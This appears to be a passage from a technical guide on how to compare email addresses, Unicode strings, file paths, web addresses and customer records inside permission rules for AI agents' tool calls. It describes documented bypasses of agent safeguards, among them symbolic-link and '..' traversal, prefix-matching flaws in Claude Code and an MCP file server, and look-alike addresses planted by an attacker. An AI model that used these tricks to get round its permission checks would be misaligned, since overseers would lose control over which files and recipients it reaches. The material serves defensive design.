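Suppose an agent may email an invoice only to an address that the user has confirmed, and the user has confirmed a.ruiz at either gmail.com or example.com. The company that owns example.com runs its own mail server, which ignores capitalization but treats dots and plus signs as ordinary characters. On that server, aruiz@example.com belongs to a different employee from a.ruiz@example.com, and a.ruiz+invoices@example.com is a separate mailbox that the accounts department reads.

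The table compares three canonicalizers. "Exact" changes nothing, and "domain only" lowercases the domain. "Gmail everywhere" lowercases the whole address, deletes dots and plus labels from the local part, and replaces googlemail.com with gmail.com. Each row compares the address shown with a.ruiz at the same domain.

| Address in the call | Same mailbox as a.ruiz? | Exact | Domain only | Gmail everywhere |
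| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aruiz@gmail.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
| A.Ruiz@gmail.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
| a.ruiz+invoices@gmail.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
| a.ruiz@Gmail.com | yes | false mismatch | correct | correct |
| aruiz@example.com | no | correct | correct | false match |
| A.Ruiz@example.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
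| a.ruiz+invoices@example.com | no | correct | correct | false match |
| a.ruiz@Example.com | yes | false mismatch | correct | correct |

"Gmail everywhere" makes the fewest errors, two compared with four and six for the other methods. Under this permit rule, however, its errors let an invoice go to the wrong people, while the other methods' errors only cause refusals.

Applying Gmail's rules only to gmail.com addresses and "domain only" to all others leaves one error in the table, the false mismatch for A.Ruiz@example.com. A rule author who works for that company and knows how its server treats capitals can remove that error by adding a separate entry for example.com.

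### When provider-specific rules are justified

Using a provider's address-matching rule in a permit rule is justified if the tool sends mail to the address and the provider applies that matching rule at exactly that domain. Gmail's treatment of dots meets this standard at gmail.com because Google documents it. There is less evidence for plus labels there, so it is worth sending a test message. Without documentation or a test, "domain only" is the right default.

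A tool that uses email addresses as account names, however, may distinguish between Gmail addresses that reach the same inbox. The payment service from the earlier examples treats a.ruiz@gmail.com and aruiz@gmail.com as two customers. They may also be different people. Google warns that it can't stop people from signing up for subscription emails with a dotted version of someone else's address. If the payment service doesn't verify addresses, a stranger could open an account under a dotted version of Anna's address, and a canonicalizer that applies Gmail's rules would treat the two accounts as the same.

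Block lists and per-recipient limits still need the looser canonicalizer. Under exact comparison, dots in a Gmail address multiply a limit, just as hyphens in an account number do, and plus labels remove it, because the user can always invent a new one. "Gmail everywhere" prevents both, but it sometimes makes two strangers at a company share one limit.

Canonicalization can't match every pair of addresses that share an inbox. Google is gradually letting users replace their gmail.com address with a new one, up to three times. Mail to all four addresses arrives in the same inbox, but the addresses may have no letters in common, so linking them requires account records. Google doesn't give the old addresses to anyone else, even after the account is deleted, so they avoid the reassignment that Thaler warns about.

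### Addresses with accents and other scripts

Email addresses may now contain characters from most of the world's writing systems. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can represent some of these characters in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, so the address josé@example.com has two spellings that look identical but do not match in an exact comparison.

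Unicode defines four normalization forms to remove such differences. The forms with a K in their names also replace characters that Unicode considers variants of others, such as the single character "ﬁ" that some fonts use for "f" and "i":

| Form | "é" becomes | "ﬁ" becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NFC | one character | "ﬁ", unchanged |
| NFD | "e" and an accent | "ﬁ", unchanged |
| NFKC | one character | "f" and "i" |
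| NFKD | "e" and an accent | "f" and "i" |

In *PRECIS Framework*, Saint-Andre and Blanchet (2017) set out the IETF's general method for preparing and comparing international strings such as usernames. They recommend NFC and warn that NFKC and NFKD can lose significant information. NFC is also the sensible choice for a permit rule about addresses. In principle, a mail server could assign the two spellings of "josé" to different people, but its own users couldn't tell the spellings apart.

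Converting to lower case is riskier outside English. In Turkish the lowercase form of "I" is "ı", without a dot, so "INFO" becomes "ınfo" under Turkish rules and "info" under English ones. Some programming languages follow the computer's language settings by default, so two gateways can produce different standard forms of the same address. Saint-Andre and Blanchet recommend Unicode's standard lowercase operation, which doesn't treat the Turkish letters specially. A layer should specify that operation and apply it only to the local parts of domains known to ignore capitalization.

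#### Rules that change their own output

PRECIS applies its rules in a fixed order: character width, any additional mappings, case, normalization, text direction, and finally a check for forbidden characters. Because normalization comes after the change of case, the procedure isn't always idempotent. In a 2017 mailing-list thread, *Applying the rules three times to get a stable output string?*, William Fisher listed characters whose results differ on a second pass under the rules for nicknames. One is "ℌ", a capital H in black-letter type:

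1. On the first pass, the case rule leaves "ℌ" alone, because this character has no lowercase form.
2. NFKC then replaces it with an ordinary "H".
3. On the second pass, the case rule turns "H" into "h".

If a layer applied the rules once to the confirmation and twice to the email call, it would compare "H" with "h" and refuse a legitimate message. Saint-Andre and Blanchet advise repeating the rules until the output stops changing, and rejecting the string if it still changes after three repetitions. Their identifier class also forbids any character that NFKC would change, so with NFC as the normalization rule, the layer rejects an address containing "ℌ" before comparing it.

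Repetition doesn't protect against Unicode updates. The data that PRECIS uses to convert wide and narrow East Asian characters may change between Unicode versions, so the standard form of an address stored last year might not equal the one computed today. The trace should keep the original address so that the layer can compute both forms with the same version.

#### Look-alike characters

Unicode normalization correctly keeps look-alike characters distinct. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" remain different characters in all four normalization forms, and addresses that differ only in this letter can belong to different people.

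Unicode Technical Standard 39 provides a way to detect such pairs by converting each string to a "skeleton", which replaces every character with a chosen representative of the characters that resemble it. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. This conversion defines an equivalence relation, but using it as the canonicalizer in a permit rule would be a serious mistake, because a confirmation of Anna's address would also cover an attacker's imitation of it. Some ordinary names would match too. The skeleton of "m" is "rn", so amy@example.com and arny@example.com have the same skeleton.

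Skeletons are useful earlier, when the user confirms the address. If the agent gets an address with a Cyrillic "а" from an attacker's message, the user sees a familiar name and says yes. The confirmed address and the one in the call are then identical, so the permit rule allows the email under any canonicalizer. To catch this, the confirmation tool can compare the new address with the user's contacts and warn the user when the skeletons match but the addresses don't.

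A simpler precaution is to refuse any address with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Saint-Andre and Blanchet say with regret that this is often the safest option. It excludes people whose addresses use other scripts, so a company with such customers may prefer to have a person review those addresses.

#### Two encodings of one domain

An international domain such as bücher.example has a second spelling in ASCII, xn--bcher-kva.example, which the domain name system uses. A canonicalizer can convert every domain to its ASCII spelling, as long as it follows the same version of the standard as the mail system. The 2003 version turns "ß" into "ss", while the 2008 version keeps it as a separate letter, so "faß" and "fass" are the same domain name only under the 2003 version.

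The conversion must apply only to the domain, the part after the "@". Klensin and Murchison forbid converting the local part, and they forbid the percent-encoding used in web addresses anywhere in an email address. The receiving host might not treat the altered address as equivalent to the original.

### The Django password reset

In December 2019, a flaw in Django, a widely used web framework, showed the risk of matching email addresses loosely and then using the version the user typed. When someone who had forgotten a password entered an email address, Django looked for an account with that address, ignoring capitalization, and sent a password reset link to the address as typed.

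The account search matched addresses more loosely than the mail system did. As Django explained in its advisory on the flaw, CVE-2019-19844, two different addresses can become equal when software changes their case or when a database applies its own comparison rules. An attacker who knew a user's address could construct another that the search treated as the same. Django then sent the password-reset link to the address as typed, which the attacker controlled, and the attacker could use the link to get into the user's account.

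The false match did harm mainly because the program checked one address and sent the link to the other. If Django had sent the link to the address in the database, the account's owner would only have received an unexpected email.

Since the fix, Django compares the addresses again after the database search, using a procedure that Unicode recommends for identifiers, and sends the link to the address stored with the account. The second change protects the user even if the new comparison contains an undiscovered error. The equivalent in an agent system is to give the email tool the confirmed address rather than the agent's own spelling of it.

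Simon Charette reported the problem after reading about a similar one at GitHub. Ignoring capitalization when looking up accounts is reasonable, since people forget how they capitalized their address when they signed up. But a password reset is a permit decision, so the strict relation is needed when comparing addresses to decide who receives the link.

### Forwarding, shared mailboxes and group addresses

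Even a perfect comparison establishes only that two addresses lead to the same mailbox, not who reads the mail. Under RFC 5321, a server may accept a message and silently forward it elsewhere. It then returns the same success code as for ordinary delivery, so neither the agent nor the rule engine can detect the forwarding. RFC 5321 describes such forwarding as common, often for security or confidentiality.

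A rule that counts people by email address undercounts those who share a mailbox. If two managers both use finance@example.com, a rule that requires approval from two different addresses would count them as one person.

The members of a group address can change between two steps of a trace. Suppose the user confirms on Monday that the agent may send a confidential report to board@example.com, and on Tuesday an administrator adds an outside consultant to the group. On Wednesday the agent sends the report to exactly the address the user confirmed, and the consultant gets a copy. Allowing only a short time between confirmation and sending makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

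The email protocol's `EXPN` command requests the members of a list from a server. Servers may refuse the request, and Klensin advises using the results only for diagnosis. Some mail systems once expanded lists to remove duplicate recipients. Klensin recommends against this because the many layers of aliases on the internet make it nearly impossible to do consistently.

Within a single company, the directory is a better source. The confirmation tool can look up the group's members and show them to the user, and the rule can require that the group have the same members when the agent sends the report. This blocks Wednesday's email, but it doesn't stop a board member from privately forwarding all their email to an assistant.

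## Comparing file paths and web addresses

A file path can come to lead to a different file while its spelling stays the same, just as a group address can gain new members. Software can compare two paths as text, using only their characters and a few rules of notation to tidy them first, or by looking up which file each one leads to in the file system. The two methods can give different results, and an agent's file tools act on the file system's result.

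Suppose an agent may send a file to a client only if the user has confirmed that file. The agent's machine runs Linux and holds these directories:

```
/
├── data/
│   ├── budget.txt
│   └── reports  →  /archive/2026/reports
├── data-old/
│   └── budget.txt
└── archive/
    └── 2026/
        ├── budget.txt
        └── reports/
            └── may.txt
```

The entry `reports` in /data is a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. When a program opens a path that passes through the link, the operating system continues from the stored path.

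### Tidying a path as text

A canonicalizer first makes a relative path absolute by putting the working directory in front of it. If the working directory is /data, "budget.txt" becomes "/data/budget.txt". The layer needs the working directory that the process opening the file has at the time of the call, because "budget.txt" names a different file if the agent has changed directory since the confirmation.

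Paths written in rules need the same care. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, a path with one leading slash in a permission rule starts from a directory tied to the settings file, and an absolute path needs two slashes. A rule in a user's personal settings that denies access to `/secrets/**` therefore protects a folder inside `~/.claude` but not the project's own `secrets` folder.

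The next step deals with the components "." and "..". A single dot means the current directory, so deleting it changes nothing. Two dots mean the parent directory, and a text canonicalizer deletes them together with the component before them. On Linux, this can change which file the path refers to.

Repeated separators usually don't change which file a path refers to. Linux, for example, opens the same file for `/data//budget.txt` and `/data/budget.txt`. But two backslashes at the start of a Windows path introduce the name of another computer, as in `\\server\share\file`, so collapsing them into one turns a network path into a local one.

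Whether letter case matters in a file path depends on the file system. Linux normally treats Budget.txt and budget.txt as two files, while Windows and macOS normally treat them as one. Individual disks and directories can differ from these defaults, so knowing the operating system isn't enough to tell whether the two names refer to the same file.

File systems also differ in how they treat Unicode forms. Linux file systems usually compare names byte by byte, so one folder can hold two files called "josé.txt", one for each Unicode spelling of "é". Apple's current file system treats the two spellings as the same name. Normalizing to NFC was sensible for email addresses in a permit rule, but on Linux a permit rule should compare file names without normalizing them.

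### Why ".." has to wait for symbolic links

The user has confirmed /data/budget.txt, and the agent calls `send_file` with the path /data/reports/../budget.txt. Text tidying removes "reports/.." and leaves /data/budget.txt, which matches the confirmation. Linux reads the path from left to right instead:

1. It enters /data and finds the link `reports`.
2. It follows the link to /archive/2026/reports.
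3. At "..", it moves to the parent of the directory it has reached, which is /archive/2026.
4. It opens budget.txt there.

The client receives /archive/2026/budget.txt, a file that the user never confirmed. Removing ".." as text is correct in some places. The `cd` command in most shells does it by default, and Windows does it for ordinary programs before looking up a file. But a canonicalizer for a Linux file tool has to resolve links and ".." together, in one pass. Most programming languages have a function for this, named `realpath` or `resolve`.

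The official Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, contains both kinds of check in its *path_security* module. One function looks only at the text of the path and counts levels. It accepts reports/../budget.txt because that path goes down one level and back up, never above its starting point. A second function, `safe_join`, resolves the path through the operating system and then tests whether the result lies inside a base directory. With /data as the base, it rejects both reports/../budget.txt and reports/may.txt, because the reports link leads out of /data. If an administrator put the link there on purpose, the server has to accept /archive/2026/reports as a second base.

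Resolving a path through the file system can have side effects. Looking up a network path may contact the computer it names, and Anthropic warns that on Windows this can send that computer the user's credentials. In recent versions of Claude Code, even a rule that allows all reading doesn't pre-approve the file tools to read network paths. A normalization layer should recognize network paths from their text and refuse them, or ask the user, before it resolves anything.

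### Documented failures in agent software

Many rules concern a whole directory. A test for paths that start with "/data" accepts /data/budget.txt, but it also accepts /data-old/budget.txt. Comparing whole components avoids this, since "data" and "data-old" are different names. Testing for "/data/" also works if the rule handles /data itself separately. Either test has to run on the resolved path, because /data/reports/may.txt passes both tests as text but resolves to a file in the archive.

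Anthropic's Filesystem server, which gives agents access to chosen directories through MCP, had both flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes access to unintended files when a path's prefix matches an allowed directory. *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, a blog post by the security firm Praetorian, attributes this to a "starts with" test. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) describes the second flaw, in which symbolic links inside an allowed directory could lead to files outside it. Versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 fixed both.

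The server tried to resolve links, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* reports that faulty error handling in this step allowed a complete bypass. The layer should refuse the call if resolution fails. The full path of a file that the agent is about to create can't resolve because the file doesn't exist yet, so in that case the layer can resolve the parent directory instead and require that it lie inside the permitted one.

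The vulnerability catalog GCVE (2025) lists a flaw in Claude Code versions below 1.0.120 that let an agent read a file blocked by a deny rule if it could reach a link to that file. The same problem returned, and version 2.1.7 fixed it, according to Anthropic's advisory on CVE-2026-25724, which GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026) reproduces.

A related gap, in which the rule contained the link, remained until version 2.1.268. On macOS, /etc is a link to /private/etc, and a deny rule for /etc didn't cover a request for /private/etc/hosts. Normalizing the path constants in a rule therefore includes following links.

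Claude Code now checks two paths for each request: the path the agent asked for and the path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match (the strict relation), and a deny rule applies if either does (the loose relation). A temporal rule can use the same relations if the layer records both paths in each event. A permit rule then requires both fields to equal those of the confirmation, while two forbid rules, one for each field, block the call if either matches.

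The file tools in PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, checked paths after normalizing them instead of before. They searched for ".." to detect an attempt to leave a directory, but normalization removes every ".." from an absolute path, so the search could never find one there. The project's advisory, which appears in CVELogic's *PraisonAI Has Path Traversal in FileTools*, recommends searching the path before normalizing it and lists 1.5.113 as the first fixed version.

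Thaler's advice to check an identifier during or after canonicalization still holds here, although that recommendation seems to contradict it. The function in the advisory was right to normalize the path first, but it then searched for the wrong thing. Normalization removes the ".." but keeps its effect, so the function should have checked whether the resulting path was inside the allowed directory. It doesn't specify an allowed directory. Even if it searched for ".." before normalizing, it would accept any absolute path that didn't contain "..". It also doesn't resolve links, as the advisory notes.

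### When a confirmed path leads to another file

Suppose /data/latest.pdf is a link to may.pdf. On Monday the user reads the file and confirms that the agent can send it to a client. On Tuesday night a scheduled job points the link to june.pdf, and on Wednesday the agent sends /data/latest.pdf. The confirmed path and the sent path are equal strings, but the client gets a report that the user has never seen.

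Resolving the path at both steps reveals the change. The layer has to resolve the path when each call occurs and store the result in the trace, because nobody can determine later where the link pointed at the time of the call. The earlier proof about normalized traces also requires the stored result, since resolution depends on the state of the disk as well as on the string.

A resolved path is still only a name. To detect that another file has taken over the name, the layer can compare file identity, which on Linux consists of a device number and an inode number, the file system's internal number for a file. To detect new content in the same file, it needs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. The table shows which values stay equal between the confirmation and the call:

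| What happened in between | Path as text | Resolved path | Device and inode | Content hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The link now points to a different report | equal | different | different | different |
| A program moved a new version into place under the old name | equal | equal | different | different |
| A program rewrote the content of the same file | equal | equal | equal | different |
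| Nothing, but the call uses a second hard link to the file | different | different | equal | equal |
| Nothing, but the call names an exact copy | different | different | different | equal |

A hard link, in the fourth row, is a second directory entry for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it contains no path, so resolving it does not reveal the file's other name.

The action determines which column the rule should use. When the agent sends a report, the content matters, so the rule should compare hashes and accept an exact copy. When the agent deletes a file, an exact copy is the wrong file, so the rule should compare identity. It should also compare the hash if the user would want to keep a newer version. Identity alone becomes less reliable over time, because a file system can reuse a deleted file's inode number. A file the agent has not created yet has no identity or content, so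 the rule can compare only the parent directory and the new name.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's commands and binds each approval to the type of action, the device and inode of its objects, their paths, all the command's arguments and a digest of the content. Each approval works only once, so a repeated request fails, and so does one that changes any of these values.

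Even when a path has just been resolved, there is a short gap before the tool opens the file. An agent or another program that can change the directory could add a link during that gap. The Go Blog warns that resolving links before opening the file is open to such races. Claude Code's file tools narrow the gap by confirming, when they open a file, that the path still resolves to the approved location.

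Linux can close the gap for a permitted directory. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, a program can open /data once and then open further paths relative to that directory. With the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the system resolves the path and checks every component in a single operation, which fails if any component lies outside the directory. The option also rejects every absolute link, so opening reports/may.txt in the example tree fails.

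A similar option, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the open directory as the root of the file system. The link would then lead to /data/archive/2026/reports. In the example, the call fails because nothing exists there. If that directory did exist, the system would open a file in it without reporting that the target had changed, so refusing the call is safer for enforcing a rule.

According to the MCP toolkit's documentation, `safe_join` checks links only once, so somebody could replace a directory with a link afterwards. The documentation suggests opening the file with the option `O_NOFOLLOW` or with a confinement function. `O_NOFOLLOW` wouldn't catch the replaced directory, because the option applies only to the last component of a path, as the Linux manual explains, and the directory comes earlier. Forbidding links in every component would catch it, but the manual advises against doing so indiscriminately,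 because links are common and a harmless system update can add one.

Go has offered confined opening through `os.Root` since version 1.24. The protection varies by platform. According to comments in Go's source code, a root on Plan 9 and JavaScript refers to a directory's name and doesn't follow the directory when somebody renames it. Confinement also doesn't identify which file inside the directory the user confirmed, so a rule about one file still needs the file's identity or a hash.

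### Web addresses with several spellings

MITRE, which maintains a catalog of common software weaknesses, gives the number CWE-647 to access decisions that rely on a web address being in standard form when it may not be. MITRE's *CWE-647* lists five other spellings that might get past a rule for www.example.com/mypage. They are not equally safe to merge:

| Spelling, all with "http" | Who decides that it is the same | Treatment in a permit rule |
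| --- | --- | --- |
| WWW.EXAMPLE.COM/mypage | the general standard | convert the host to lower case |
| www.example.com/%6Dypage | the general standard | decode %6D to "m" |
| www.example.com:80/mypage | the rules for "http" | drop the default port |
| www.example.com/mypage/ | the server | keep distinct |
| 192.168.1.1/mypage | the network and the server | keep distinct |

MITRE calls all five equivalent, but a server may return different pages with and without the final slash, and many sites can share one IP address. For a forbid rule, the final-slash and IP-address variants belong in the looser relation.

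The second row uses percent-encoding, which writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. Decoding is safe for letters, digits, hyphens, periods, underscores and tildes. An encoded slash, %2F, is ambiguous because some servers treat it as a separator and others as part of a name. Decoding everything is also not idempotent, since %2541 becomes %41 on the first pass and "A" on the second. If the layer decodes only the safe characters, %2541 stays unchanged.

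Apache APISIX, a gateway that checks web requests before passing them to the services behind it, has had this kind of flaw more than once. In 2021 its block list checked the raw address, so according to Apache, a rule against addresses beginning with /internal/ did not block the same address with a repeated slash. The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-94269, arose from normalization itself. According to Apache's notice of October 1, 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-647*, the flaw occurred in some configurations where a permissive route overlapped a protected one. The gateway applied the permissive route's policies to an encoded path, but the service behind it answered from the protected endpoint. The flaw affected versions 2.14.1 through 3.18.0, and version 3.19.0 fixes it.

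A better canonicalizer in the gateway would help only if it decoded every unusual encoding exactly as the service does. MITRE therefore recommends rejecting any path that isn't already in the expected form. Rejecting a tool call does little harm, since the agent can read the error and resend the path in that form.

Too much normalization can be just as harmful. Cargo, the Rust package manager, treated two registry addresses as the same if they differed only by a ".git" ending. Most Git hosting sites ignore this ending, but Cargo also applied the rule to a newer type of registry on ordinary web servers, where the two addresses can belong to different people. It could then send a user's access token for one registry to the other. The Rust Security Response Team's *Security Advisory for Cargo (CVE-2026-5222)* (2026) rates the severity as low because an attack needs very unusual conditions. From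 Rust 1.96 on, Cargo drops the ending only for registries that use the git protocol.

Prefix tests also fail on host names, because a host name ends with its largest unit, whereas a path begins with it. Whoever owns attacker.example can create any name that ends in it, including one that begins with a trusted site's name. Claude Code once compared domains with a "starts with" test, a flaw that Praetorian reported and Anthropic fixed (CVE-2026-24052). Its rules now match the host name and ignore capitalization and a final dot. In most positions, a wildcard matches only text that contains no dots, so `example.*` matches example.org but not example.evil.com.

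Like a symbolic link, a web address can lead to different content over time. A short address may redirect to GitHub today and elsewhere tomorrow, and the owner of a page can change it at any time. If the user approves a script after reading it, the agent should run the copy the user read, or check that a new download has the same hash before running it.

### What a gate that resolves targets could decide

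Before the gate that Jing tested judges a command, a separate component follows any links and works out the action, the files it would affect and the disk zone each file is in. The gate then uses this information, rather than the names in the command, to allow the action, deny it or ask a person. It gave the expected answer on all 61 prepared cases, in two rounds. When software on a Linux test machine consulted the gate before running 65 scripts, the number of scripts with harmful effects that should have been blocked fell from 25 to zero, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, a Linux security system that also restricts access by path, failed to prevent eight of the 25 effects when Jing gave it the same policy. One reason was that a list of permitted locations can't stop a program from destroying a location it may write to.

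Jing points out that one author wrote both the test cases and the rules, so both may overlook the same problems. To look for such gaps, Jing introduced 50 deliberate errors into the gate, and the tests detected 46. In one of the four missed errors, the gate tidied the text of the paths that a request declares instead of resolving their symbolic links. No test declared a path that passed through a symbolic link, so the original and altered gates gave the same answers.

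The study also examined how well rules written for Windows carry over to Linux. Of 82 doubtful rules, 43 had a Linux form, 21 differed only in mechanism or were already covered, 16 didn't apply in this setup, and two remained unresolved. Of the 25 rules that Jing had first labeled as having no Linux counterpart, only four turned out to have none. Those four concern the Windows registry and a Windows management interface, which had no equivalent on the Linux test machine.

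One rule, which protected a path written with the variable `%windir%`, changed meaning in translation. Windows ignores case in variable names but Linux doesn't, so on Linux the lower-case spelling refers to a different variable or to none, and the translated rule protects something else. Network paths had no faithful translation, because translating them would have required inventing a policy for where Linux mounts remote disks. Rules that protect a directory by name, such as the one where a version-control system keeps its data, also had no equivalent in a gate that works only with zones. For such rules, a layer has to keep the name alongside the resolved location.

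A network request may have effects without naming a file for the gate to resolve, so the lack of a path doesn't make an action harmless. The gate also checks each statement of a script separately. If one statement changes `PATH`, the list of directories the system searches for programs, and the next starts a program by its bare name, the gate can't determine which file will run. Requiring the full path of every program removes that uncertainty. The gate can then hash the program file to identify a renamed copy, but somebody has to maintain the list of known programs that the gate needs to make a decision based on the hash.

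## Matching names and records to one person or account

The canonicalizers for amounts, addresses and paths handle different spellings of the same value. But when the user says "pay Anna", the payment tool needs an account number, which can't be derived from the name. Software has to search the customer records and decide whether one of them describes the person the user means. Deciding whether two descriptions or records refer to the same person, company or account is called entity resolution.

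### Adding up the evidence

The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. It still generally does best in comparisons of methods, and Germany's statistical office uses a variant of it, according to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026).

The method compares two records field by field. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free linkage program, explains the two probabilities that each field needs:

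- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is about a half for sex and tiny for a birth date.

An agreement adds log₂(m/u) to a running total, and a disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The total is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds that the records match.

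Say a user forwards a refund form with Anna Ruiz's name, postcode and birth date. The agent finds a customer record with the same name and postcode but a different birth date:

| Field | m | u | Observed | Weight in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 0.9 | 0.01 | agrees | log₂(0.9 / 0.01) = 6.5 |
| Postcode | 0.95 | 0.001 | agrees | log₂(0.95 / 0.001) = 9.9 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.003 | disagrees | log₂(0.03 / 0.997) = −5.1 |
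| Sum | | | | 11.3 |

A total of 11.3 bits multiplies the odds of a match by about 2,570, but a match can still be unlikely because the starting odds are very low. If the company has 100,000 customers and one of them is Anna, the odds that any given record is hers rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 0.026 to 1, a match probability of 2.5%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 strangers, about one would share Anna's name and postcode but have a different birth date (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.997). Anna's own record would show that pattern only 2.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.03). The record is therefore about 39 times more likely to be a stranger's than Anna's.

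Some products display a score that leaves out the starting odds. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details* gives a formula for such a score. The formula in effect assumes starting odds of 1 to 1, so it would turn the same 11.3 bits into a score of 0.9996. Health Samurai advises users to treat the score as a ranking, not a probability, but a rule author who missed that advice might well permit every refund that scores above 0.99.

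Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule has two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person. William Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, describes in what sense this is optimal: for given limits on both kinds of error, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. That holds only if the probabilities are right. With thresholds at 99% and 1%, the example company would decide as follows:

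| Form and record | Weight in bits | Match probability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three fields agree | 24.7 | 99.6% | same person |
| Name and postcode agree, birth date missing | 16.4 | 46% | ask a person |
| Name and postcode agree, birth date differs | 11.3 | 2.5% | ask a person |
| Only the name agrees | −2.9 | below 0.001% | different people |

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Families violate this assumption. A mother and daughter who are both called Anna Ruiz share a postcode because they live together, but their birth dates differ. The true probability in the third row is therefore probably below 2.5%.

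*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out that name comparison usually relies on string similarity, so an abbreviated name or one in another script counts as a disagreement even when the person is the same.

### Language models as matchers

A language model can instead read both records whole and say whether they match. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues tested this in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) on records of sanctioned people, companies and politicians from 293 sources. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect matcher. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 99.0, GPT-5.2 Pro 98.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 95.5. The rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production scored 91.3. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

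The scores are less impressive than they look, because 76.9% of the pairs match. A program that always answered "same" would score 87.0. F1 also combines two errors that a rule author needs to keep apart. The counts that Smith and colleagues publish give these rates:

| Matcher | Different entities judged the same | Same entity judged different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
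| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

For a permit rule, the left column shows the more dangerous errors. GPT-4o's 4% means that it would let through one in 25 wrong candidates, though these are hard cases that an earlier filter kept because they share names or other details with the real match. For a forbid rule, the right column matters more, and the matcher with the lowest F1 is the safest. OpenSanctions deliberately sets its threshold low because analysts check the hits.

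The prompt also favors matches by instructing the model to answer "same" unless it finds a contradiction, and not to count a missing field as one. That suits a block list, but in a permit rule it would let a confirmation containing only the name "Anna Ruiz" match every customer with that name.

A matcher's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained matchers of three designs and three sizes on nine datasets, in 1,215 training runs. Larger models did not consistently match better, and when the test data differed from the training data, they sometimes relied more on shortcuts and made more false matches. A company that wants to use such a matcher has to test it on the company's own records, including pairs of customers who are easy to confuse.

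### Why a score cannot replace equality

It may be tempting to let the engine call two payees equal whenever a matcher scores them above some threshold. Near matches are not transitive, so the author might then repair the relation by treating everything that a chain of matches connects as one entity. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, show how this goes wrong with three restaurant records:

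| Record | Name | Address | Score against the next record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sakura Sushi | 42 Oak St, Portland | 0.91 |
| 2 | Sakura Sushi | none | 0.88 |
| 3 | Sakura Sushi | 8 Elm Ave, Seattle | |

The second record contains nothing that conflicts with either of the others, so it matches both, and the software merges two restaurants that it never compared directly. On a benchmark of five million records, this chaining reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. It did no harm on a small, clean set of restaurants and helped a lot on a set of citations, where the matcher made few false matches. Pavani and colleagues recommend directly comparing several records from each group before merging the groups, and refusing the merge if any pair conflicts. They also reject a match outright when certain fields differ, such as the phone number.

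A score can also change when the two records stay the same. The 11.3 bits from the refund form give a match probability of 2.5% in a company with 100,000 customers, but 96% in one with 100. A rule with a fixed probability threshold would accept the record in the small company and stop accepting it as the company grew.

With language models, the effect can go the other way. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, gave models verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They varied only the number of verified records. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of similarly named companies when it saw one verified record and 24.5% when it saw sixteen. The share of true matches it recognized also rose, from 11% to 71%, but most of the change came from a greater tendency to accept records. In six open-weight models, the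 rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

In a temporal rule, the verified records would be the suppliers in earlier confirmations. A payee that the matcher rejects on Monday could pass on Friday only because the trace now contains more records of the supplier it resembles. One wrong match can also lead to more. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record of a different company, one model's acceptance of that company's other records rose from 30.8% to 55.1%. The effect of having more verified records did not appear on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company.

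Replacing the model also changes verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 makes slightly fewer false matches than GPT-4o but misses about nine times as many true ones, so switching between them would change which payments a rule allows, even if the rule and the trace stayed the same. If a matcher contributes to a decision, the trace should store the matcher's verdict and version. Otherwise, nobody can reproduce the decision later.

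### Sanctions screening as a forbid rule

A forbid rule can use a similarity score if a person examines the hits. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes lists of people, companies and ships that US businesses may not deal with. An agent that pays invoices needs a rule against paying anyone on those lists. Exact comparison would miss a listed person whose name is spelled differently on the invoice, so the rule needs loose matching.

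OFAC's free search tool compares a name with its sanctions lists and gives each result a score of up to 100. According to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), the tool matches names by both characters and sounds, but matches other fields by characters alone. At the default setting of 100, it returns only exact matches, so users have to lower the setting for looser matching. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a value and leaves the choice to each user's assessment of risk.

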